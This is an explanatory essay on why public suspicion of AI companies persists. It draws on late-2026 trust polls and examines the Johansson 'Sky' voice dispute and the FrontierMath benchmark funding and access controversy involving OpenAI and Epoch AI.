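# Trust in AI developers and why suspicion of misconduct outlasts denials

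## What outsiders can know about an AI company, and how far they trust it

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the models behind chatbots and other AI products. People outside these companies regularly accuse them of misconduct, including training on material they had no right to use, inflating test results, and giving a false account of how they made a product. The evidence that would settle such an accusation is usually in files that only the accused company holds, such as an inventory of the data a model trained on, or an email in which a product team explains why it chose one actor's voice over another's. Outsiders can't open these files, and if the company reports what they contain, the public is hearing it from the party with the most to lose.

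Outsiders have to decide how far to believe an AI company. Their suspicions often persist despite the company's denial and later evidence in its favour, and sometimes turn out to be right.

Two disputes involving OpenAI illustrate this. In May 2024 the actor Scarlett Johansson said that Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, sounded like her own, after she had turned down OpenAI's offer to voice the product. OpenAI replied that Sky was a different actor's natural voice. The second dispute concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems used to measure and compare AI models) of very hard mathematics built by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI announced a record score on it in December 2024. Within weeks, the wider public learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of its problems, which led critics to suspect an unfair advantage.

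### Trust, rumour and related terms

To trust someone is to rely on their word or conduct without being able to check it. A customer who watches the cashier count out the change doesn't need to trust the cashier. Trustworthiness means being competent and honest enough to deserve that reliance. The public can misjudge a company's trustworthiness, for example by distrusting one that has always told the truth, so a poll that finds low trust in AI companies measures public opinion and is only very indirect evidence of the companies' conduct.

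An accusation is a claim that a particular party did something wrong. A rumour is a claim that circulates before anyone has established whether it is true. It may turn out to be true, although in everyday speech the word often implies falsehood. An accusation becomes a rumour when people pass it on before anyone can check it. A denial is the accused party's statement that the accusation is false. For an outsider, it has the same weakness as the accusation, because both rest on somebody's word.

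A correction is published evidence, or a statement, that an earlier claim was false or incomplete. Anyone can issue one, and companies sometimes have to correct their own announcements, as critics do their charges. Verification means checking a claim against evidence that does not depend on the word of the person who made it. People then no longer need to trust the company on that point, although most will have to trust whoever did the checking.

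### Doubts about competence and doubts about integrity

People can distrust a company for different reasons. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman named three qualities that lead one party to trust another. Ability is skill in the matter at hand. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person doing the trusting, beyond any wish for profit. Integrity is holding to principles that this person finds acceptable, such as honesty. A chatbot that invents a legal citation raises doubts about its maker's ability. The Sky and FrontierMath accusations are about OpenAI's integrity, not its ability to produce a pleasant voice or a strong mathematical model.

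Americans express both sorts of doubt when they talk about AI at length. When the polling company YouGov used an automated interviewer to ask people for their views, more of them brought up distrust of the information AI produces than distrust of the companies. Still, 32% discussed corporate responsibility, mostly in negative terms. One respondent said of the companies, "I do not trust them to make decisions not influenced by profits." In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's scheme, that is a complaint about benevolence, and it doesn't depend on whether AI companies have lied.

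The same evidence affects doubts about a developer's competence and doubts about its honesty differently. One impressive performance is strong evidence of ability, since an incompetent team could hardly have managed it by luck, and one bad day does little to refute it. But dishonest people tell the truth most of the time, so a long run of accurate statements proves rather little about honesty, while a single proven lie makes people reconsider everything that came before. A developer can therefore answer doubts about its competence by releasing a better model, but this won't reassure somebody who thinks the company lied about the last one. If the suspicion is that the company cheats on tests, a higher score may even strengthen that suspicion.

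Many events could be either misconduct or an honest mistake. If a company fails to mention who paid for a benchmark, the omission looks the same from outside whether the company was careless or hiding something.

### What the public can inspect and what it cannot

Anyone can use an AI company's products. A listener can record a synthetic voice and compare it with an actor's voice in a film, and a programmer can put thousands of questions to a chatbot and count the errors. These tests provide evidence of what the product does, but the tester has to infer how the company made it and with what intention.

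Anyone can also see published benchmark scores, and if the model has been released, outsiders can often rerun the test. A matching result confirms that the company reported the score correctly, but it doesn't show whether the training data included the problems or their answers.

Outsiders can also read the technical reports, safety reports, policies and blog posts that companies choose to publish, but the company decides what goes in them. For *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, Just Capital, a nonprofit that rates companies on how they treat the public, reviewed the public disclosures of 1,002 of the largest US-based companies in August 2026. It looked for nine AI-related items, such as board oversight, data protection and the prevention of harm. It found that 498 companies disclosed nothing on any of the nine, and only 10% had published a policy that explicitly addresses preventing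 harm, deception or manipulation. Only Salesforce covered all nine, so OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which were all in the sample, each left out at least one. Most of the 1,002 companies use AI but do not build it, so the headline figure is a poor guide to the developers themselves. The review also checked only whether companies had published policies, not whether they followed them.

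Court filings can reveal more than a company discloses voluntarily. In a lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, and witnesses who lie under oath risk punishment. But someone must first bring a claim the law recognises. Courts may seal the most sensitive exhibits, and a settlement can end the case before decisive documents become public.

Outsiders can't see most of what an accuser would want. A developer may describe its training data in general terms, but it keeps the full list of sources private, along with the results of internal tests it decided not to publish. Contracts with data suppliers, actors and benchmark makers often bind both sides to secrecy, so the other party can't speak freely either. Private messages between employees, which are the best evidence of what people intended, normally reach the public only through a leak or a court.

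AI companies have ordinary reasons to keep their training data, its sources and their employees' messages private. The data is commercially valuable, a list of sources invites lawsuits, and employees expect some privacy. An honest company and a dishonest one would keep largely the same files closed, so secrecy alone is weak evidence of guilt, and a company with nothing to hide finds that hard to prove.

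### Public trust in late 2026

Americans are wary of AI, and by the end of 2026 pollsters had asked about it in enough different ways to show that the wariness did not depend on how the questions were worded. The AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. The poll's question about trust concerned politicians, and 39% said that neither party could be trusted to do a good job of handling AI.

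*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026, Our World in Data) compares five surveys from that year. All used random samples, and they were Quinnipiac's of 1,397 adults in March, Gallup's of 3,270 in May, Pew's of 3,488 in June, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's of 1,320 in June and July, and Ipsos's of 2,545 in October. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the answer choices. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited about AI in daily life, and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. Quinnipiac had people choose between more harm and more good, and 34% chose good, so Pew's 9% does not mean that hardly anyone sees a benefit.

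Those questions are about the technology. Fewer pollsters ask about the companies, and their questions differ. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence in US companies that develop and use AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) is about businesses in general. The release for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a question about the people who run AI companies, and Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025) covers one about who should set and enforce the rules for AI.

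| Source | When, and how many | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February 2026; 5,119 adults | US companies, "to develop and use AI responsibly" | 59% had not too much confidence or none |
| Gallup | 4–11 May 2026; 3,270 adults | Businesses, to use AI responsibly | 27% trusted them "a lot" or "some" |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; US adults | The leaders of AI companies | 3% had a lot of trust, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none |
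| Fathom | 28 August–4 September 2025; 2,036 interviews | Tech companies, on AI governance | 50% trusted them |

Fathom's 50% is much higher than the other three results, which broadly agree that roughly a quarter of Americans express some trust and a clear majority express little or none. Fathom's survey is a year older than Quinnipiac's, and it put tech companies beside the federal government, which only 35% trusted to govern AI well. Respondents may have been judging which of the two would do the job less badly.

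Trent (2026) gives a lower figure in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers*, a blog post from November. It says about 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, but names no poll, date or sample. The figure isn't implausible, because letting companies decide takes more than "some" trust in their leaders, so the share would probably be below an already low 24%. But without the original question, a reader can't tell whether the alternative was the government, independent experts or nobody in particular, and Fathom's result shows how much that could matter. Until someone produces the poll, the 15% deserves less weight than any row of the table.

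### What the polls leave out

Distrust of AI, distrust of companies and distrust of one developer are different things, though easily confused. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked how much of the time people could trust information generated by AI. Someone who doubts the product's accuracy could answer "hardly ever" and still think its makers honest. People also use AI tools they do not fully trust, as Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote a Rutgers study on AI use, has noted. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes the study's online survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026, which used a non-random sample. In that survey, 72% had used a major AI tool, while 46% had confidence in AI to act in the public interest.

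Questions about companies have a similar problem. Gallup's term "businesses" covers any bank or supermarket that uses a chatbot, and an international survey item in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is about whether companies that use AI will protect personal data. Neither is specifically about the few firms that train the most capable models, let alone OpenAI.

Trent argues that the public doesn't distinguish between AI laboratories, so one laboratory's failure counts against all of them. Polling partly supports this. Morning Consult, a polling company, tracks trust in more than 3,000 brands, and Laughlin (2026), in *AI Trust Report 2026*, found 60% of the AI brands in the most distrusted quarter, compared with the 25% expected if brands were spread evenly. But the other 40% were outside that quarter, which would be odd if people saw all AI companies as the same.

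The level of distrust also doesn't show what caused it. In the Pew study, the share with little or no confidence in companies was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, but it rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of corporate reputations, the parties' views of AI companies were similar in 2024 but had since diverged, during a new presidential administration that favours rapid AI development. Democrats and Republicans were judging the same companies over the same two years, so a good part of the change probably comes from politics rather than from anything the companies did.

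Public concern about AI had already risen before the two disputes. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Johansson's complaint came in 2024 and the FrontierMath dispute in 2025.

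## The Sky voice dispute between Scarlett Johansson and OpenAI

OpenAI began looking for ChatGPT's voices in early 2023, when it brought in outside casting directors. The fullest dated account of the casting is OpenAI's own blog post, *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), published the week of the dispute. The casting team put out a call for actors on 10 May 2023 and received more than 400 submissions within a week. The team cut the list to 14 and presented its favourites to OpenAI, where an internal group chose five. In June, OpenAI hired the actress who became the voice of Sky, and she and the other four flew to San Francisco that summer to record.

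On 11 September, after those recording sessions, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Johansson to voice ChatGPT. She had played Samantha, an AI system that a lonely man falls in love with, in the 2013 film *Her*. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman named *Her* as his favourite science fiction film that same September. OpenAI says Johansson would have been a sixth voice alongside the other five, while she recalled an offer to voice the system itself. She declined through her agent a week later. On 25 September OpenAI released the five voices, including Sky.

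Sky then stayed in ChatGPT for almost eight months. Some listeners noticed a likeness to Johansson during that time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), but it didn't become a public dispute until OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold a far more natural spoken conversation. By OpenAI's dates, Altman contacted Johansson's team again on 10 May 2024, told them about the launch and asked if she would reconsider. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o on 13 May, using Sky, and Altman posted only the word "her" on X. Johansson said his second approach came two days before the demonstration, rather than three. By her account in Axios' *Scarlett Johansson says lawyers got OpenAI to shut down "Her" voice* (2024), the system was out before the two sides could speak.

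Johansson's husband, Colin Jost, soon had to read out a joke about the resemblance on *Saturday Night Live*. OpenAI withdrew Sky on 19 May. The next day Johansson said in a statement carried by Fortune (2024) that she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" that Altman would pursue a voice so like hers. Her lawyers had sent OpenAI two letters asking exactly how it made Sky, and she said the company had taken the voice down "reluctantly". Altman replied that Sky "was never intended to resemble hers", that OpenAI had cast the actress before contacting Johansson, and that he was sorry the company hadn't communicated better.

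OpenAI's blog post of 19 May had already stated that Sky's voice belonged to a different professional actress. But the first version left out Altman's original approach to Johansson, and OpenAI added it only on 22 May. The omission may have been innocent, since OpenAI was in talks with her team and might have thought the offer was private, but it meant that the public first learned the most suspicious fact in the affair from Johansson.

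Also on 22 May, The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* (2024) that OpenAI hired the Sky actress months before Altman first spoke to Johansson. The newspaper had seen documents, heard recordings, and interviewed casting directors and the actress's agent.

By then people were accusing OpenAI of several things. Some thought it had cloned Johansson's voice from her recordings. Others thought it had looked for a soundalike after she refused, or that it wanted the public to hear her in Sky and took advantage when they did. Lawyers argued that she might have a claim even if OpenAI never used her recordings. The evidence and the answer are different for each of these.

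### Did OpenAI clone her recordings?

Johansson's statement complained that Sky sounded like her and asked how OpenAI had made the voice, but it did not accuse the company of cloning hers. The cloning theory came mostly from people on social media, who guessed that OpenAI had built Sky from the soundtrack of *Her* or other recordings of the actress.

The best evidence that OpenAI did not clone Johansson's voice is the natural voice of the actress who recorded Sky. Washington Post reporters listened to short recordings from her first voice test and thought her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. If they were right, Johansson's recordings aren't needed to explain how Sky sounds. The reporters judged only by ear, but anyone who still believes in cloning has to suppose that OpenAI hired and recorded an actress who already sounded like Sky and then used someone else's voice.

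Two groups also compared the voices by computer. Rijul Gupta, who runs the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, gave IT Brew a file showing no match between Johansson and Sky, and called cloning "very unlikely". His company sells this kind of software, and IT Brew gave no error rate for the test. Gupta cautioned that only OpenAI knows whether it used Johansson's voice. Researchers at Arizona State University found the two voices "similar but likely not identical".

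So the cloning accusation is almost certainly false. OpenAI's underlying speech model may still have learned from a large collection of audio that happened to include Johansson's films, though outsiders can't check. But objecting to that would be a complaint about training data in general, and it wouldn't explain why Sky sounds more like her than Breeze or Juniper does.

### Did it look for a soundalike after she refused?

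If these dates are right, OpenAI could not have hired Sky's actress in response to Johansson's refusal. It hired the actress in June, recorded her in June or July, and approached Johansson on 11 September. Johansson declined about a week later, and OpenAI released Sky a week after that. Casting and recording Sky and the four other voices had taken months.

OpenAI had a strong interest in those dates and chose which documents to give the Post. The actress and her agent stayed anonymous, and the agent cited her client's safety as the reason. Both also had a financial interest in OpenAI's reputation, because the company pays its voice actors for as long as it uses their voices. The casting directors were outsiders, but OpenAI had paid them too.

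Even so, the June hiring date deserves a good deal of confidence, because a false one would have been hard to sustain. The casting directors, the agent and the actress would all have had to go along with it, while Johansson's lawyers were demanding this history and could have sued to get it.

It remains possible that OpenAI wanted a voice like Johansson's from the start and looked for one before asking her. The evidence against this weaker version of the charge is thinner. The casting flier called for non-union actors with warm, engaging and charismatic voices who sounded between 25 and 45, with no request for anyone like Johansson. The agent told the Post that the actress said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, said that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, made the decisions alone, and that Altman was travelling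 the world during much of the casting. Murati told NPR, the US public radio network, that she hadn't known what Johansson sounded like until people began comparing her with Sky.

All of these people worked for OpenAI or took its money, and what they were vouching for is hard to document. A contract can show that a company hired someone in June, but not that nobody ever said, in person or in a private message, that the assistant should sound like Samantha. Someone choosing among the finalists could also have preferred one because she sounded like Samantha, and never told anyone. NPR's reporter noted that it was still unknown whether Altman had privately told the casting team to take Johansson as an inspiration.

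The records also have a gap concerning the later version of Sky. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that the five actors did further work for GPT-4o's new voice capabilities. It gave no date for that work, so some of it may have come after Johansson's refusal. The voice test that the Post heard was from the original casting, so it can't show what directions the actress received later. Her agent's denial, if accurate, covers that period too, but there is less other evidence to support it.

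The actress also said that she had never been compared to Johansson "by the people who do know me closely". This claim is narrower than Ars Technica's headline, *Sky voice actor says nobody ever compared her to ScarJo* (2024), and it's believable because people who know a voice well tend to think of its owner when they hear it. Jang, who had spent many hours listening to the actress, likewise thought Sky sounded nothing like Johansson, apart from some shared breathiness and huskiness.

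### What the voice analysis measured

NPR asked the speech laboratory at Arizona State University to measure how similar Sky's voice was to Johansson's. The results appear in *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT*, an NPR story on the site of its member station Michigan Public. The researchers used several AI models to compare Sky's audio from the May demonstrations with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice scored closer to Sky's than 98% of the others.

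The models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar to Sky than Johansson. Sky's voice was slightly higher and more expressive than Johansson's, even compared with her performance in *Her*, while Johansson's was a little breathier. But the researchers also estimated the length of the throat and mouth that would produce each voice, and got the same figure for both.

The likeness that Johansson and her friends heard was therefore real. But the models compared only sounds, so their scores can't show whether OpenAI coached an actress to imitate Johansson or picked a voice it liked without thinking of her. Sky often scored as more similar to Keri Russell than to Johansson, though nobody suspects OpenAI of imitating Russell.

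The 98% figure also means that about 12 of the 600 actresses were roughly as close to Sky as Johansson or closer. Any woman's voice would have about a dozen actresses in its nearest 2%. Sky's case is odd because Sky's group included the actress Altman had tried to hire. If the casting team had picked a voice at random, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 50.

However, the casting team was looking for a warm, approachable voice that would inspire trust, not choosing at random. Altman wanted Johansson because, by her account, he thought people would find her voice comforting. Two searches for much the same quality can easily lead to similar voices. The similarity is still some evidence against OpenAI, but much weaker than it would be if the odds of a coincidence were 1 in 50.

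### Did OpenAI want the resemblance, or use it?

Most of the evidence on this comes from Altman. Johansson took his post as an insinuation that the similarity was intentional, and many other people did too. The post could also have been an innocent reference to the film's idea rather than to the actress. *Her* is about talking to a computer, OpenAI had just shown a computer people could talk to, and Altman had earlier praised the film as "prophetic" about how people would use chatbots.

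Samantha never appears on screen in *Her*, so most viewers identify the film's AI with Johansson's voice. When Altman's post invited comparison with the film, he was also inviting people to think of Johansson, who he knew had turned him down. It's fair to conclude that he used the association with the film to promote the product. It's less clear whether he also had Sky's sound in mind, and the post can't show why OpenAI had picked that voice nearly a year earlier.

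Sam Altman's second approach to Johansson is harder to interpret. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that it counted against the company. He asked why OpenAI would contact her just before the launch if it had no intention of sounding like her. "That would have to be explained," he said. OpenAI says it still hoped to add her as a future voice. The timing is consistent with that, but also with OpenAI having noticed the resemblance and wanting her permission before millions of people heard it. Ars Technica suggested a third possibility, that OpenAI hoped to replace the Sky actress with Johansson, much as the director of *Her* had replaced the film's original voice actress with her. That conflicts with OpenAI's account, in which Johansson would have been a sixth voice, not a replacement for Sky.

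OpenAI clearly wanted Johansson's voice, because it has admitted asking for it twice. It probably also wanted people to think of *Her*. Nobody has proved that OpenAI chose or shaped Sky to sound like Johansson, and there are decent reasons to think this either fairly likely or unlikely.

The withdrawal of Sky is poor evidence of wrongdoing, though some people saw it as a confession. OpenAI had good reason to drop one of its five voices when a famous actress's lawyers wrote to it a week after a major launch, whatever the voice's origins. Altman continued to deny that the resemblance was deliberate. "It's not her voice. It's not supposed to be," he told a conference that month.

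### The right of publicity

Johansson might have had a case even if OpenAI didn't clone her voice. Many US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their own name, picture or likeness. According to *Can someone own a voice?*, an explainer from the free-speech organisation FIRE, a plaintiff must prove that people can identify her in the disputed material, that the defendant gained a commercial advantage, that she didn't consent, and that the use cost her money.

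The leading case on imitated voices arose from a 1985 advertising campaign for Ford. Ford's agency, Young & Rubicam, was making a series of commercials around hit songs of the 1970s and tried to book the original singers. Bette Midler's manager refused, so the agency hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years. It played her Midler's recording of "Do You Want to Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as possible. Many of Hedwig's friends thought they were hearing Midler.

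A lower court compared the defendants' conduct to that of a thief but found no law against it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, overturned that ruling. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.*, Noonan (1988) first explains why the more obvious laws didn't help the singer. Copyright protects fixed works such as recordings, but a voice isn't one. California's publicity statute covers the use of someone's actual voice, but the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's.

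But the court held that California's common law, which judges develop case by case, also protects a performer's identity. A seller commits a wrong if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Judge Noonan added that this did not outlaw every imitation of a voice in advertising. Midler eventually won $400,000, according to *J385*, a University of Oregon course page on communication law.

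Several parts of Midler's case fit Johansson's situation well. Johansson's voice is at least as famous as Midler's was. Judge Noonan also asked why the advertisers had approached Midler if they did not value her voice, and Johansson's lawyers could have asked the same about Altman's two offers. That would establish that OpenAI valued Johansson's voice, but not that Sky imitated it.

Johansson's case looks weakest on imitation. In Midler's case, the replacement singer, Hedwig, was imitating Midler on instructions, and the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that company officials conceded this at the trial. Ars Technica misread the case when it said it hadn't mattered that Hedwig used her natural voice. If the Sky actress was speaking normally and nobody had asked her to sound like anyone else, the resemblance alone would not meet the test in *Midler*. Johansson's lawyers would have needed evidence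 that OpenAI picked the actress for that resemblance.

The order of events, which OpenAI emphasized, matters less in law. The court in *Midler* described the wrong as deliberate imitation, and a company can imitate someone it has never tried to hire. The singer Tom Waits relied on the same principle when he won $2.6 million from the snack company Frito-Lay, which had used a Waits impersonator in a Doritos commercial. Borella and Rich (2024) write that Waits had turned Frito-Lay down beforehand, but Ars Technica reports that the company never tried to hire him.

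Johansson would also have had to persuade a jury that people could identify her in Sky. Both sides could have used the Arizona State analysis, her lawyers by citing the 98% figure and OpenAI's by citing the results for Hathaway and Russell. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, thought her case was "pretty strong" but not as clear-cut as the earlier ones, because the impersonators of Midler and Waits were performing material that listeners associated with those singers. Sky answered users' questions, and nobody could think that Johansson had recorded every answer. Borella and Rich note that her case also differs because it concerns a speaking voice rather than a singing voice.

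Johansson appears never to have sued. The Shortcut's *Scarlett Johansson is suing OpenAI* announced a lawsuit in May 2024, when there were only lawyers' letters. FIRE later wrote in an explainer that she "has yet to sue". All-In Predictions (2025), a website whose machine-written checks are weak evidence on their own, found no report of a suit or a settlement by November 2025. Without a lawsuit, no court ruled on the resemblance, and her lawyers never got the chance to demand Altman's messages about the casting, which might have answered the question NPR left open.

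### How people tell the story later

The technology news site TechRadar promptly covered the casting records in a May 2024 article, *The ChatGPT ‘Sky’ assistant wasn't a deliberate copy of Scarlett Johansson’s voice*. The article reported on the other actress, the date of her hiring and her agent's denial, and remarked that Altman's post didn't help his case. In August 2026, TechRadar published an opinion column, *When I heard the released demo, I was shocked, angered*. The columnist mentioned neither the records nor the other actress, and wrote of OpenAI's "impersonation" of Johansson and of AI executives who "brazenly co-opt another person's identity".

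A different journalist wrote the column, for a series based on famous quotations, so he may never have seen the earlier article. The same thing happened at The Washington Post, which had first reported on the records. In February 2026 it reported that David Greene, a former NPR host, was suing Google over an AI voice that he believed was his. The article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also ran, briefly mentions a ChatGPT voice that "resembled" Johansson's, but that passage does not mention the other actress.

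Two more retellings from 2026 bring the total to four. *The Future Is Always Listening* (Wright, 2026), a Gizmodo article about a new OpenAI voice model, recalled one that "sounded suspiciously similar" to Johansson but didn't mention the different actress. eWeek's *Scarlett Johansson Joins Hollywood Stars in Blasting AI Giants for 'Theft'*, about a campaign against AI companies that Johansson had joined, was the only one of the four to mention that actress. It presented her as OpenAI's claim, without the recordings that reporters had heard or the agent they had interviewed. These four retellings are illustrations rather than a sample, so they can't show how common the omission is. Two of them spend no more than a sentence on Sky, and the word "resembled" is accurate.

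Accounts of the dispute can make OpenAI look worse by omitting the actress or by misdating Sky's release. *Can celebrities lose the right to their voice?* (von Keitz, 2025) dates the release to May 2024, after Johansson had declined. FIRE, which does mention the voice actor, places Altman's post one day before Sky's release, although Sky had been available since September 2023. Johansson's statement called Sky the "newest" system. A May 2024 release would have given OpenAI eight months after her refusal to find and train a soundalike, which makes the accusation easy to believe, but the actual release came one week after she refused.

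## The accusation that OpenAI had an unfair advantage on FrontierMath

Eight months after OpenAI withdrew Sky, critics accused it of having an unfair advantage on FrontierMath, a mathematics test. The organisation that ran the test confirmed part of the accusation within days.

FrontierMath consists of several hundred original problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that more than 60 mathematicians had contributed to the version Epoch introduced in November 2024. Its Tiers 1 to 3 range in difficulty from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4, added later, consists of research-level problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* estimates that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and that the hardest take days.

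To answer a problem, a model submits a short piece of code that returns a number or formula, and a program compares the result with the stored answer. Guesses are rarely correct, because most answers are large whole numbers or complicated expressions. The weak point is that a developer with the stored answers could train a model to give them without doing the mathematics. An honest developer can do the same by accident if the problems and answers appear on web pages it collects as training data. Both cases are called contamination, which means that test problems or answers are in a model's training data. Epoch tried to prevent it by keeping nearly all the problems unpublished.

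Leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems when the benchmark came out. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a livestream that every model then on offer still scored below 2%, but that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it answers, rather than during training. OpenAI had run the test itself, and outsiders couldn't repeat it because o3 wasn't yet on sale.

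### How the funding came out

On the day of the o3 announcement, Epoch posted a fifth version of its FrontierMath paper, with a new line thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI. "Support" could have meant money, advice or free use of OpenAI's models, and the line did not indicate that OpenAI had access to the problems.

In January 2025 a contractor who had worked for Epoch complained on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who study AI risk, that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath without the contributing mathematicians knowing. The contractor had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers and used them for "validation", which can mean checking a model's performance during development.

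Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied under the post with an apology. He confirmed the funding and OpenAI's access to "a large fraction of FrontierMath problems and solutions". On 21 January, Meyer brought the dispute to a wider audience in his Fortune newsletter, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (2025). He wrote that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch to keep quiet until the day it unveiled o3.

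Later that month, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems that formed the core of the benchmark, and it owned them. Epoch could test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot version.

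The accusation of hidden funding was correct, and both organisations share the blame. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. Epoch asked before the benchmark's launch in November but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. For about six weeks, readers of the FrontierMath paper had no way of knowing that an AI company had paid for the benchmark.

The accusation of undisclosed access was also correct, and it matters more, because a company can help with the expense of writing hard problems without seeing them. OpenAI could see most of the problems and its competitors could see none, which was an advantage whether or not OpenAI misused its access. Epoch admitted that it had not explained the access or the ownership when it announced the partnership in December. Even someone who had read the new acknowledgement would therefore have misunderstood Chen's comparison,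 which set OpenAI's results on problems it owned against the results of rivals who had never had those problems.

The mathematicians had a separate grievance because most of them, according to The Decoder, had believed that only Epoch would use their work. Some might have refused to help an AI developer, or asked for more money. An honest score for o3 wouldn't resolve that grievance, because they had lost the chance to decide whether to help and on what terms.

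### How Epoch's account changed

In his first reply, Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had most of the problems but had not seen a separate "hold-out set", which let Epoch check a model's abilities for itself. He wrote as though Epoch already had this set. A hold-out set is a group of benchmark problems whose solutions the developer doesn't get, so a good score on them can't come from having seen the answers.

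Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, gave a different account on Reddit. In comments collected in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model*, he wrote that Epoch was "currently developing" the held-out set and had not yet verified OpenAI's 25% score. He promised to test o3 on problems to which OpenAI had "zero prior exposure", and added, "This will be airtight." The later blog post confirmed that the set was unfinished. It would have 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions.

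That was weaker than what either man had described. The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a set like this barely deserved its name, because if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could pay them or others to do the same.

Romer was right that the arrangement wasn't foolproof. Withholding the solutions protects well against carelessness, because OpenAI can't accidentally train on answers it never had. It does little to prevent fraud, though the kind Romer described would require dozens of specialists to solve secret problems for OpenAI, and any of them could later talk about it.

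Epoch's account of its contract also changed. Besiroglu first wrote that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing who had funded the benchmark or that OpenAI had access to the data. In the blog post, Epoch said the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The two statements are compatible if the contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI but let it mention an unnamed company. Besiroglu had also said that some mathematicians knew an AI lab had provided funding, but not which one. Still, the blog post made clear that much of the silence was Epoch's own failure, after Besiroglu's first statement had suggested that OpenAI imposed it.

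Besiroglu said OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. The blog post described ownership, access and permissions in some detail but didn't mention a ban on training. OpenAI therefore had a contract that controlled what Epoch could say in public, while Epoch had only a verbal promise against the use that would most damage the benchmark. A written promise would have forced the two sides to agree on what counted as training and given Epoch something to enforce, though outsiders still couldn't have checked whether OpenAI kept it.

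These shifts are mostly evidence about Epoch. They look more like the result of poor communication within a small organisation than planned deception, since Epoch's own staff supplied the corrections, which made Epoch look worse. But they came at a bad time, because outsiders deciding whether to believe OpenAI's score had to rely on Epoch, and within about a week it had revised two of its statements to them.

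### Whether OpenAI trained on the problems

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted OpenAI to reveal how much it had trained "directly or indirectly" on the material. Meyer asked the company a similar question but had not received an answer by the time he published.

Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, denied the accusation on X soon afterwards. He wrote that the company had not used the benchmark's data "to guide the development of o1 or o3", and had not trained on the problems, on material derived from them, or on anything aimed at the benchmark. He said his team downloaded FrontierMath long after finalising the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. The LessWrong contractor responded that, if this was true, spreading the rumour about validation had been a mistake.

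McAleese's statement is more useful than a general assurance of honesty because it gives an order of events that one dated message or download record could disprove. It also covers the use of test results to steer development, which Besiroglu's verbal agreement on training didn't clearly rule out. But those records are inside OpenAI, and McAleese was speaking about o1 and o3, not later models.

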